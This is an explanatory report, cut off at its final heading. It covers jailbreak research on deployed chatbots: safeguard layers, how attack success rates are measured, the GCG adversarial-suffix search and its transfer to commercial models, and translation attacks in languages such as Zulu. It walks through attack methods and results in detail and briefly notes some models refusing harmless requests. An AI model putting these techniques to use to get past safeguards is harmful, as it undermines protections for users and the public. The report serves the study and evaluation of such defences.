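# Attacks on Deployed Chatbots Found by Outside Researchers, and How the Developers Responded

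## What protects a deployed chatbot, and how can an outsider test it?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, on social media since its release in late 2022. Since 2023, university groups, government institutes and independent testers have also looked for them methodically in products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and published the results. Most of these outsiders have black-box access, meaning they see only a system's responses to their messages. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output.

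Chatbots need to refuse some requests because of how developers build them. In the first stage, called pretraining, the large language model inside a chatbot learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which includes plenty about poisons, fraud and breaking into computers. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. At that stage it may explain how to forge a prescription as readily as how to bake bread, so companies add protection before releasing it to the public.

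### The layers around the model

OpenAI and Anthropic protect their chatbots in much the same way, with refusal training, safety classifiers, account rules, and later review of traffic.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's September 2026 release, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on attempted jailbreaks so that it would learn to refuse those too. Outsiders can see the refusals, which the model writes in its own words, but not the training examples or the detailed policies that set the limits of a permitted answer.

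A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. OpenAI runs two on Astra's conversations. A fast classifier flags messages related to biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning classifier sorts the flagged response by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. For riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. If their pattern suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen until another check clears or blocks it.

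Anthropic makes some of its safeguards visible to users. When a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, the user normally gets a notice and an answer from a less capable Claude model, labeled with that model's name, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Other interventions are harder to see. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that configures the model, when a classifier suspects that someone wants spam or malware. To an outsider, a reply steered this way could look much like the result of stricter refusal training.

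Classifiers also block some harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic says it set a wide "safety margin" around cybersecurity on Fable 5, accepting more of these false positives in order to miss fewer dangerous requests. At launch, it said that under 5% of sessions on average triggered the model's safeguards. A tester has to consider mistaken refusals, because a company can defeat almost any jailbreak by refusing more requests of every kind.

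Some safeguards apply to a user's account rather than to individual messages. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, restrict it or ban it once it crosses a risk threshold, and it switches Astra to a more cautious refusal setting for accounts it rates as higher risk. A researcher who has spent a week sending harmful requests may therefore be testing a stricter system than a new user meets, with no reliable way to tell. For vetted security teams, Astra refuses less. It completed 2.4% of one set of exploit-writing tasks under ordinary access and 92% under the company's programme for approved defenders. The public sees little of these account measures except totals. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company banned 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, but these totals don't show how many of the bans were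 related to jailbreaks.

Review after the chatbot replies is the hardest layer for an outsider to observe. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, searches the summaries for patterns that no single message would reveal, and monitors hacker forums for new methods. A user whose jailbreak works may lose the account days later, but an experiment that scores only the reply will count the jailbreak as a success.

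Even a careful outsider often has to guess which layer stopped a request. OpenAI hired four private firms to attack Astra and gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, which it says let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would. OpenAI's main published jailbreak scores for Astra measure the model without the production classifiers, so they don't describe the system that customers use.

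### Why refusal training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early and influential explanation of why safety training fails. It proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and used each to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other. In a mild example from the paper, GPT-4 refused to say which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. The researchers then added an instruction to open the reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model tends to follow that instruction because it is harmless, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow the cheerful opening. On 32 harmful requests, this method worked on GPT-4 22% of the time,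 compared with 3% for the plain requests. When the researchers replaced the cheerful phrase with "Hello!", the rate fell to 6%, which suggests that most of the increase came from the wording of the opening.

Mismatched generalisation means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. An example is the stop-sign question written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols (email programs use it for attachments). Large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but the examples in safety training are probably almost all in ordinary language. An attack that combined encoded requests with encoded answers worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3. The weakness came with the ability to read Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, mostly lacked.

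Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly, since they had no access to the weights or training data of either model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) later supported mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time. The 2023 paper also predicted that making models larger would not by itself fix either problem. Consistent with this, Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The large gains came from companies that invested in classifiers and special training, though his team had still broken every model it tried.

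### Counting successes

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it obtains a compliant answer, as scored by a stated judge. For *n* requests and up to *K* attempts at each, a common form is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\,\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeds, so the rate is a fraction of requests, not of attempts.

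The experimenter chooses three parts of the formula, and each choice can change the result substantially. The numbers below are invented and describe one attack on one unchanged chatbot.

| Judge counts as success | Attempts per request | Test requests | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply without a refusal phrase | 1 | 20 harmful | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Only a usable harmful answer | 1 | 20 harmful | 2 of 20 | 10% |
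| Only a usable harmful answer | 10 | 20 harmful | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Any usable answer | 1 | 10 harmful, 10 innocuous | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The third row assumes that every request has the same 10% chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. In the last row, the chatbot answers the ten innocuous questions, as it should, but those answers count as successful attacks.

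Published research has found gaps this large and larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into rarely used languages and put them to three open-weight models. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases scored the attack at 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

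Differences in the number of attempts make success rates just as hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined an earlier study that had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival built on adversarial suffixes (strings of text, found by automated search, that make a model more likely to comply). The study had allowed its own method 392 responses per request and the rival only one. They then put another study's requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge. Wei's headline result of 100% for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 needs the same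 caution, because it counts a request as broken if any one of 28 attacks succeeded.

The choice of attack settings also affects the measured success rate. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the success rate of an attack's best single setting was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests that at least one tested setting could break.

Chouldechova and colleagues found test questions labeled "harmful" that asked for tips on using dating apps. Prompts can also be designed to be harder for one model than another. Astra refused 97.3% of OpenAI's test jailbreaks on high-risk biology, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8%, but OpenAI points out that it generated the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. The gap is real on those prompts, and half of them came from an attacker program that wasn't used in Astra's training. But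 the result doesn't mean that Sol would answer 94% of the harmful biology requests it receives in ordinary use.

Judges make mistakes as well, and not equally often on every model. If a judge correctly flags a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, then an attack with a true success rate α will on average measure

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

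In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge undercounts successful attacks on one system and overcounts them on the other.

Davies uses a cruder measure, the time his team needs to break a system. One of two models released six months apart took about ten minutes to break, and the other took over seven hours. The topic mattered nearly as much. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. These times depend on the attackers' skill, but unlike a percentage, they show how much work it takes to break a safeguard.

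### What a company can do with a finding, and how to tell

Suppose a researcher reports ten prompts that each hide a forbidden request in a crossword. If there is no visible change, all ten keep working. An example block stops those ten and almost nothing else, so an eleventh crossword gets through. A technique-level fix also stops new crosswords. A product change alters what users can do or see. For example, the company might remove an option the trick relied on from the API (the interface through which other software calls the model), or restrict the model to vetted customers.

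Even a fix aimed at a whole attack technique doesn't stop other techniques. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play. The model refused every request made with AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak that worked on 75% of the same requests with GPT-4. But it also refused a harmless control question made with AIM, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

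Even if a chatbot changed after a finding was reported, the finding may not have caused the change. The most direct evidence that it did is a statement from the company, although a company has reasons to sound responsive and may be vague about what it did. Acknowledging a finding is much weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged the results in *Jailbroken* before publication, which shows only that they had received them.

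If an attack stops working soon after a paper describes it, that is only weak evidence that the paper prompted the fix, because companies alter their systems all the time. Wei and colleagues collected their data for each model within six days to limit the effect of such updates. Companies also look for jailbreaks themselves. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search on Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and the company says it found and mitigated new jailbreaks in the process. A fix that arrives a month after a paper may be entirely due to an internal team, or to another outsider who reported the same weakness privately. A long delay doesn't rule out the paper's influence either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning the jailbreaks from all its previous testing periods on the new model, so an old finding can shape a much later release.

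A retest may show the difference if it uses the same requests, judge and number of attempts as the original. Otherwise, an attack can appear fixed by chance. One that works one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time on an unchanged system. A good retest repeats each prompt many times, tries new prompts made by the same method, and includes harmless requests to check whether the model is just refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI suspects that some of the high robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the Astra family, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

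Retesting a published attack shows what changed in the chatbot, but usually not whether the publication prompted the change. The exception is when the published prompts fail but close variants still work. A general improvement in training would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the publication almost certainly caused it. A fix that stops the whole technique could have had other causes, so crediting it to an outside finding also requires confirmation from the company.

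## Did blocking the published suffixes remove the weakness they exposed?

Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by asking for a cheerful opening phrase, but a person had to think of the phrase. On 27 July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes a program that computes text with a similar effect. The program produces adversarial suffixes, in this case jumbles of words and punctuation that an attacker pastes after a forbidden request.

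The program needs a model's weights and gradients, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private, so the team ran it on open models, which anyone can download. They hadn't planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had already broken Meta's open model when Zifan Wang, one of the authors, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, where it also worked. When an attack built on one model also works on another, researchers call it transfer.

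### How the search finds a suffix

The program tries to control only the start of the reply. Zou and colleagues aimed for an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, such as "Sure, here is how to hotwire a car". A model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. Aiming for one exact set of instructions would exclude many other possible answers, and the suffix would be useless for any other request. They included the restatement because a suffix that aimed only for "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

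A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let $x_{1:n}$ be the whole input, including the request and the suffix, and let $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ be the desired opening, which is *H* tokens long. The program tries to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\big)$$

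The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely, from about 13.8 when the model gives it one chance in a million to about 0.7 at one chance in two. The search can change only the suffix.

Text is awkward to optimise because a token can't turn gradually into another token. But the model receives each token as a long list of zeros with a single 1 in it, and the gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in any entry of that list. One calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible token at every position in the suffix. The estimates are rough, since a real swap replaces the whole token, so Zou and colleagues used them only to draw up a shortlist. They named the method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It repeats four steps:

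1. At each of the suffix's 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most favourable gradients.
2. Build 512 candidate suffixes, each of which makes one randomly chosen swap from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on every candidate and calculate its true loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from it.

*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later overview of the work by Zou and colleagues, gives the vocabulary of Llama models as about 32,000 tokens. With 20 positions, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step. The program shortlists 5,120 of them and tests 512, or 0.08% of the total. A full run of 500 steps tests at most 256,000 suffixes, fewer than the number of swaps available at the first step.

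AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. With the same number of tests per step, its suffix for a small Llama 2 chat model worked on 35% of new requests, compared with 84% for GCG. The gradients may matter less than testing swaps across positions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) replaced the gradient shortlist with random tokens in a related attack on a small open model. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%.

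To make one suffix work on many requests, the program sums the losses for 25 of them. It starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. To encourage transfer, it also sums the losses of several models that share a vocabulary. The team made two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chatbot. In one run, transfer to the commercial models improved for the first half of the search and then declined, probably because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the open models.

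### What the suffixes did to each commercial model

Zou and colleagues tested the suffixes on 388 new requests and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. These are their success rates, in percent:

| What followed the harmful request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
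| The better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these suffixes, tried in turn | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's introduction gives an attack success rate of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, but the attacks worked much less often on GPT-4. The body of the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. These figures are a few points above those in the table, which also shows a large gap between the two models. The introduction's only figure for Claude is 2.1% for Claude 2, or about eight of 388 requests. The attacks succeeded on nearly half of the requests to Claude Instant 1, an earlier Anthropic model.

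The bottom row is also the most generous count, because a request is treated as broken if any of four suffixes worked. For GPT-4, the best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests. Google's PaLM 2 gave varying answers to the same prompt, so the team collected eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Its 66% success rate therefore reflects up to 32 replies per request.

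Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers explained much of the difference between companies. That training made Vicuna resemble ChatGPT, and attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and its imitations. Claude 2's score could be low partly because nobody had built the attack on an imitation of Claude. Claude's chat site, unlike the API, also seemed to filter incoming messages. The computed text wasn't always necessary, either. One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, which brought the success rate close to 100%.

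### What the companies blocked

The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Cade Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* on the day of publication that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had learned of the methods earlier that week. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told him that the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said that its chatbot, Bard, already had guardrails like those the research proposed and that Google would keep improving them. In the same report, Meta defended its decision to release models openly.

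Google told SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still adjusting its Bard Safety Classifier and that an internal team was looking for new prompts that got around Bard's rules. Both efforts were already under way, and no company announced a change made because of the paper.

On publication day, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) tried one of the published suffixes on ChatGPT, and it worked. By the following week, many of the examples had stopped working, according to Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT*. On 21 August, TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* (2023) reported that most providers had updated their models to block the attack. These reports are weak evidence. Popular Science attributed the change to the disclosure but described no test, so it may have been repeating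 the researchers' prediction that their examples would "likely cease to function".

A suffix can also stop working by accident. *Snare* (2026) tested its own suffixes on three families of open models. The suffixes' success rates were high but fell to zero after light further training of each family. A routine update to a chatbot could have disabled a published suffix in the same way.

Zico Kolter (2023), one of the paper's authors, gave the most informative account in a December 2023 talk, also titled *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. He thought the companies had only added a text-matching rule for the exact string that had appeared in the press, probably because so many people were submitting it. He had opened the talk with a live demonstration in which GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to hotwire a car, then explained it when a suffix was added. The demonstration worked on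 the first attempt, but Kolter said that it usually worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to break.

If Kolter is right about the rule, the companies blocked only the one string that the press had printed. He was speaking from outside the companies and hedged his account, so the block is likely but not certain. There is much stronger evidence that the method still worked on GPT-3.5 more than four months after publication, because the audience watched it work.

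Kolter said that about two months before the talk, the team's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT for a time. The chatbot would start to write an answer, then go back and decline. He guessed that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use, but he couldn't confirm this. If he was right, the moderation model was close to a fix for the technique itself, not just for the published suffixes.

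Anthropic's Claude 2 already resisted the suffixes when Zou and colleagues tested it, so their paper can't have caused that resistance. Kolter said that Anthropic later gave Claude 1 the same protection, and that his team could still break it with a little manual work.

### Making new strings and making them transfer

On the paper's companion web page, Zou and colleagues wrote that their method could produce a "virtually unlimited number of such attacks". They released the code, so anyone with a suitable computer could try. Generating a suffix was slow at first. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) estimated that a full run took about 12 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Even at that rate, attackers could make too many strings for a company to block one at a time. But the claim covers only how many strings the method can produce. A string that breaks the open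 model used to make it may not work on ChatGPT, and the same 2023 study found that success dropped sharply on models other than Vicuna.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer much more widely. They repeated the original procedure with the original combinations of open models, made three suffixes for each, and tried them on 13 open models. They measured only the increase in success over the plain request, which excludes answers the model would have given anyway. They judged success with a language model instead of a list of refusal phrases. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling 7B. Even suffixes made directly on Llama 2 13B raised the attack's success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average.

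The developers of the resistant models had all trained them on people's or other models' judgments of which of two answers was better. Vicuna, Guanaco and similar models had learned only by imitating example answers, and many of them were easy to attack. Zou and colleagues built all their transferable suffixes on this second type of model, which makes the 2023 results look less general. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from either result, since OpenAI might have patched the models without telling anyone.

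Other researchers have found that good suffixes exist but are rare. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) generated 100 suffixes for a small Qwen model and found one that worked on an unusually wide range of requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma model, and most of them worked on more than the one request they came from, though the threshold for that was only 2% of 741 requests. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* argues instead that GCG suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when made on one model with one request. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Meade and colleagues measured whether a typical run succeeds, while an attacker can make hundreds of suffixes and needs only one good one.

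Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, a group that includes Kolter, investigated what sets the good ones apart. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They relied on an earlier discovery about model activations. If one averages the activations that harmful requests produce and subtracts the average for harmless requests, the difference is a direction closely tied to refusing. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix moved the model away from that direction:

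$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \text{push}=\langle a_{\text{request}},v\rangle-\langle a_{\text{request}+\text{suffix}},v\rangle$$

*a* stands for the model's activations at the end of the input, a bar marks an average, and the angle brackets measure how far the activations point along *v*. A large push means the suffix makes the model's internal state look much less like the state in which it refuses.

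Suffixes with a large push were the most likely to transfer, and requests that had triggered little refusal to begin with were the easiest to break. Movement in other directions mattered less, by an amount that varied between models. Similarity of meaning between requests hardly mattered, and some suffixes failed on the request they came from but worked on others. Ball and colleagues then used these findings to make attacks more successful, which is better evidence than correlation alone. All four models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, so the results don't establish how often suffixes transfer to a commercial chatbot. But they help explain why blocking strings works so poorly. If a suffix works by shifting the model's internal state, a filter for particular strings will miss every other string that causes the same shift.

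### Transfer to newer commercial models

Suffixes copied from open models now do poorly against several newer commercial models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) allowed 15 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. With GCG suffixes, the success rate was 99% on GPT-3.5, 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. With the same number of attempts and no suffixes, the rates were 56%, 7% and 5%, so the suffixes did slightly worse than the plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4.

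The GPT-3.5 result also shows that the attack still worked on the model where it had worked best, three years after the paper. The low scores on the other two models are harder to interpret. If a test uses suffixes that have been public for years, companies may have blocked them or trained against them, so a low score doesn't show whether new suffixes would work.

Hofer and colleagues avoided that problem by making new suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and keeping only those that worked on it. Their attack was prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. This is harder than a jailbreak in some ways, because the agent has to perform a specific action, not just produce text. The suffixes worked about 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but under 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and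 Claude Sonnet 4.5. No company could have blocked these new strings in advance, so the low rates on those three models reflect poor transfer.

The cause is much less clear. Newer commercial models differ from GPT-3.5 in size, data, refusal training and the filters around them, and the companies haven't said which of these changes, if any, they made in response to suffix attacks. The resistance is also uneven. Hofer and colleagues' best suffixes reached a 7.7% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Learning to Inject* (2026), another study of prompt injection, trained its strings on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and one recurring pattern hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash on up to 70 combinations of user task and hidden instruction. *TAO-Attack* (2026) presented a new universal suffix that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but gave only example answers for those models, without success rates.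 Luo and Han measured a 44% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 for Adaptive, a rival attack that they also class as transferable, but 9% on GPT-4o.

Other text attacks can still jailbreak these models, even though computed suffixes transfer to them poorly. In Luo and Han's test, an attack that disguises the request inside a structured format succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, given 36 attempts per request. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reported a success rate of about 80% for another text attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the answers got low scores for harmfulness.

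Attackers can also practise on the commercial model itself, without relying on transfer. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections and tested it on two OpenAI models, allowing ten attempts per task. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, the attacker model initially succeeded on 6.1% of tasks, and further training against Terra raised this to 45.0%. Without any more training, it then succeeded on 7.3% of tasks against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most resistant model in the same family. The researchers did not train it against Sol because they couldn't afford the queries.

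## Why did GPT-4 refuse in English but comply in Zulu, and what did developers change?

In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 answered harmful requests after they used Google Translate to put them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Researchers call these low-resource languages because little text in them is available for training. The attack needed no other tools, whereas computing an adversarial suffix takes an open model, powerful hardware and hours of searching.

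### How the translation attack worked

Yong and colleagues used the 520 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues had released with their suffix attack. They translated each one into 12 languages with Google's translation service, gave the translations to GPT-4, and used the same service to translate the replies back into English. They added no role play, suffix or other trick. They set a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to choose its most probable next token every time, which removes most of the randomness from its replies.

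They then sorted the replies by hand into three groups. A bypass stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one step towards it. A rejection declined the request or claimed not to understand the language. Unclear replies were nonsense, misreadings, or descriptions that gave the user nothing to act on. Only bypasses count as successes. These are the percentages of the 520 requests:

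| Language | Bypass | Rejection | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (untranslated) | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Mandarin | 2.7 | 96.0 | 1.3 |
| Arabic | 3.7 | 93.8 | 2.5 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Ukrainian | 2.3 | 96.0 | 1.7 |
| Hebrew | 7.1 | 91.9 | 1.0 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Hmong | 28.8 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
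| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |

Five requests succeeded in English and 276 in Zulu. Refusals were rarest in Hmong, but two-thirds of the Hmong replies were unclear. In Hmong and Guarani, GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request into English. Some replies misread the request, for example by treating a computer "script" as a theatre script. The attack therefore works best in a language that the model understands well enough to answer but often fails to refuse in. In the test, both conditions were met most often in Zulu.

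Yong and colleagues attribute the difference to mismatched generalisation, meaning that GPT-4 had learned some Zulu but its safety training hadn't carried over to it. They couldn't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-4 learned languages like Zulu.

They also tried several older jailbreaks on the same requests. AIM, the role-play prompt, succeeded on 56%. The instruction to begin with a cheerful phrase succeeded on only 2.5%, compared with 22% of Wei's requests. The two sets of requests differ, but Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added defences against some of the published methods. If so, those defences did little to stop plain translation.

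### Where the 79% comes from

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the success rate for an attacker who tries each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and needs only one of the four to work. This combined rate can't be lower than the rate of the best single language, and it rises whenever a weaker language succeeds on a request where the best one failed. Individually, the four languages average 35%. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been $1-0.469\times0.569\times0.712\times0.840$, or about 84%. The measured rate was 79.04%, because 109 requests failed in all four languages. The combined rate was 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

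Press reports compared the 79% success rate, which allowed four translations per request, with the English rate of under 1%, which allowed only one try. Four independent tries at the English rate would succeed about 4% of the time, so the extra tries explain little of the difference. The 53% for Zulu alone is still the fairest measure of the effect of changing the language. The 79% is a reasonable estimate for a determined attacker, who can easily try four translations.

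### Failures that nobody intended

The same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), mostly by researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, examined how the problem affects ordinary users. It distinguished accidental failures, in which someone simply asks in their own language, from deliberate ones, in which an attacker adds a jailbreak. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The researchers sent the translated requests alone to test for accidental failures, and added the AIM jailbreak in English to test for deliberate ones. GPT-4 judged the replies after Google had translated them into English. In a pilot, its judgments had agreed closely with those of human raters.

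These are the percentages of requests that got an unsafe reply:

| Model and method | English | Average of nine other languages | Any of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), request alone | 0.6 | 10.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4, request alone | 1.0 | 6.0 | 27.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with AIM | 72.1 | 80.9 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 28.3 | 40.7 | 79.0 |

The 79.0% in the bottom row comes from combining nine languages with a separate jailbreak and is unrelated to Yong's figure.

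Without AIM, GPT-4's unsafe rate rose from 3.6% in high-resource languages to 10.2% in low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to come across harmful content by accident. But every request in the test was harmful, so the ratio applies only to people who ask such questions. In Bengali, Deng and colleagues measured 12.7% on GPT-4, close to Yong's 13.3%, though the two studies used different requests and judges.

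An unsafe reply can also hurt a user who isn't trying to attack anything. In one of Deng's examples, someone asked about hiding self-harm. ChatGPT refused in English and Chinese but gave unsafe replies in Thai and Swahili.

Adding the AIM jailbreak prompt mostly eliminated the difference in unsafe rates between high-resource and low-resource languages. When Deng and colleagues also translated AIM, ChatGPT's unsafe rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT no longer understood the instruction well enough to follow it. Machine-translated requests had a slightly higher unsafe rate than human-translated ones (11.2% against 10.2%), so an attacker doesn't need to know the language.

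Deng and colleagues also tested a remedy. They wrote 50 English training examples, 15 about harmful requests and 35 about ordinary ones, and had ChatGPT translate them into the nine languages. They then trained ChatGPT further on the resulting 500 examples through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning API. The unsafe rate fell from 10.2% to 4.0% for plain requests and from 80.9% to 60.0% with AIM. Such a large effect from so few examples fits the explanation that safety training had covered these languages poorly. However, as the share of safety examples grew, the model did worse on general tests of reasoning, possibly because most of the training answers were brief refusals.

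### Were the answers any use to an attacker?

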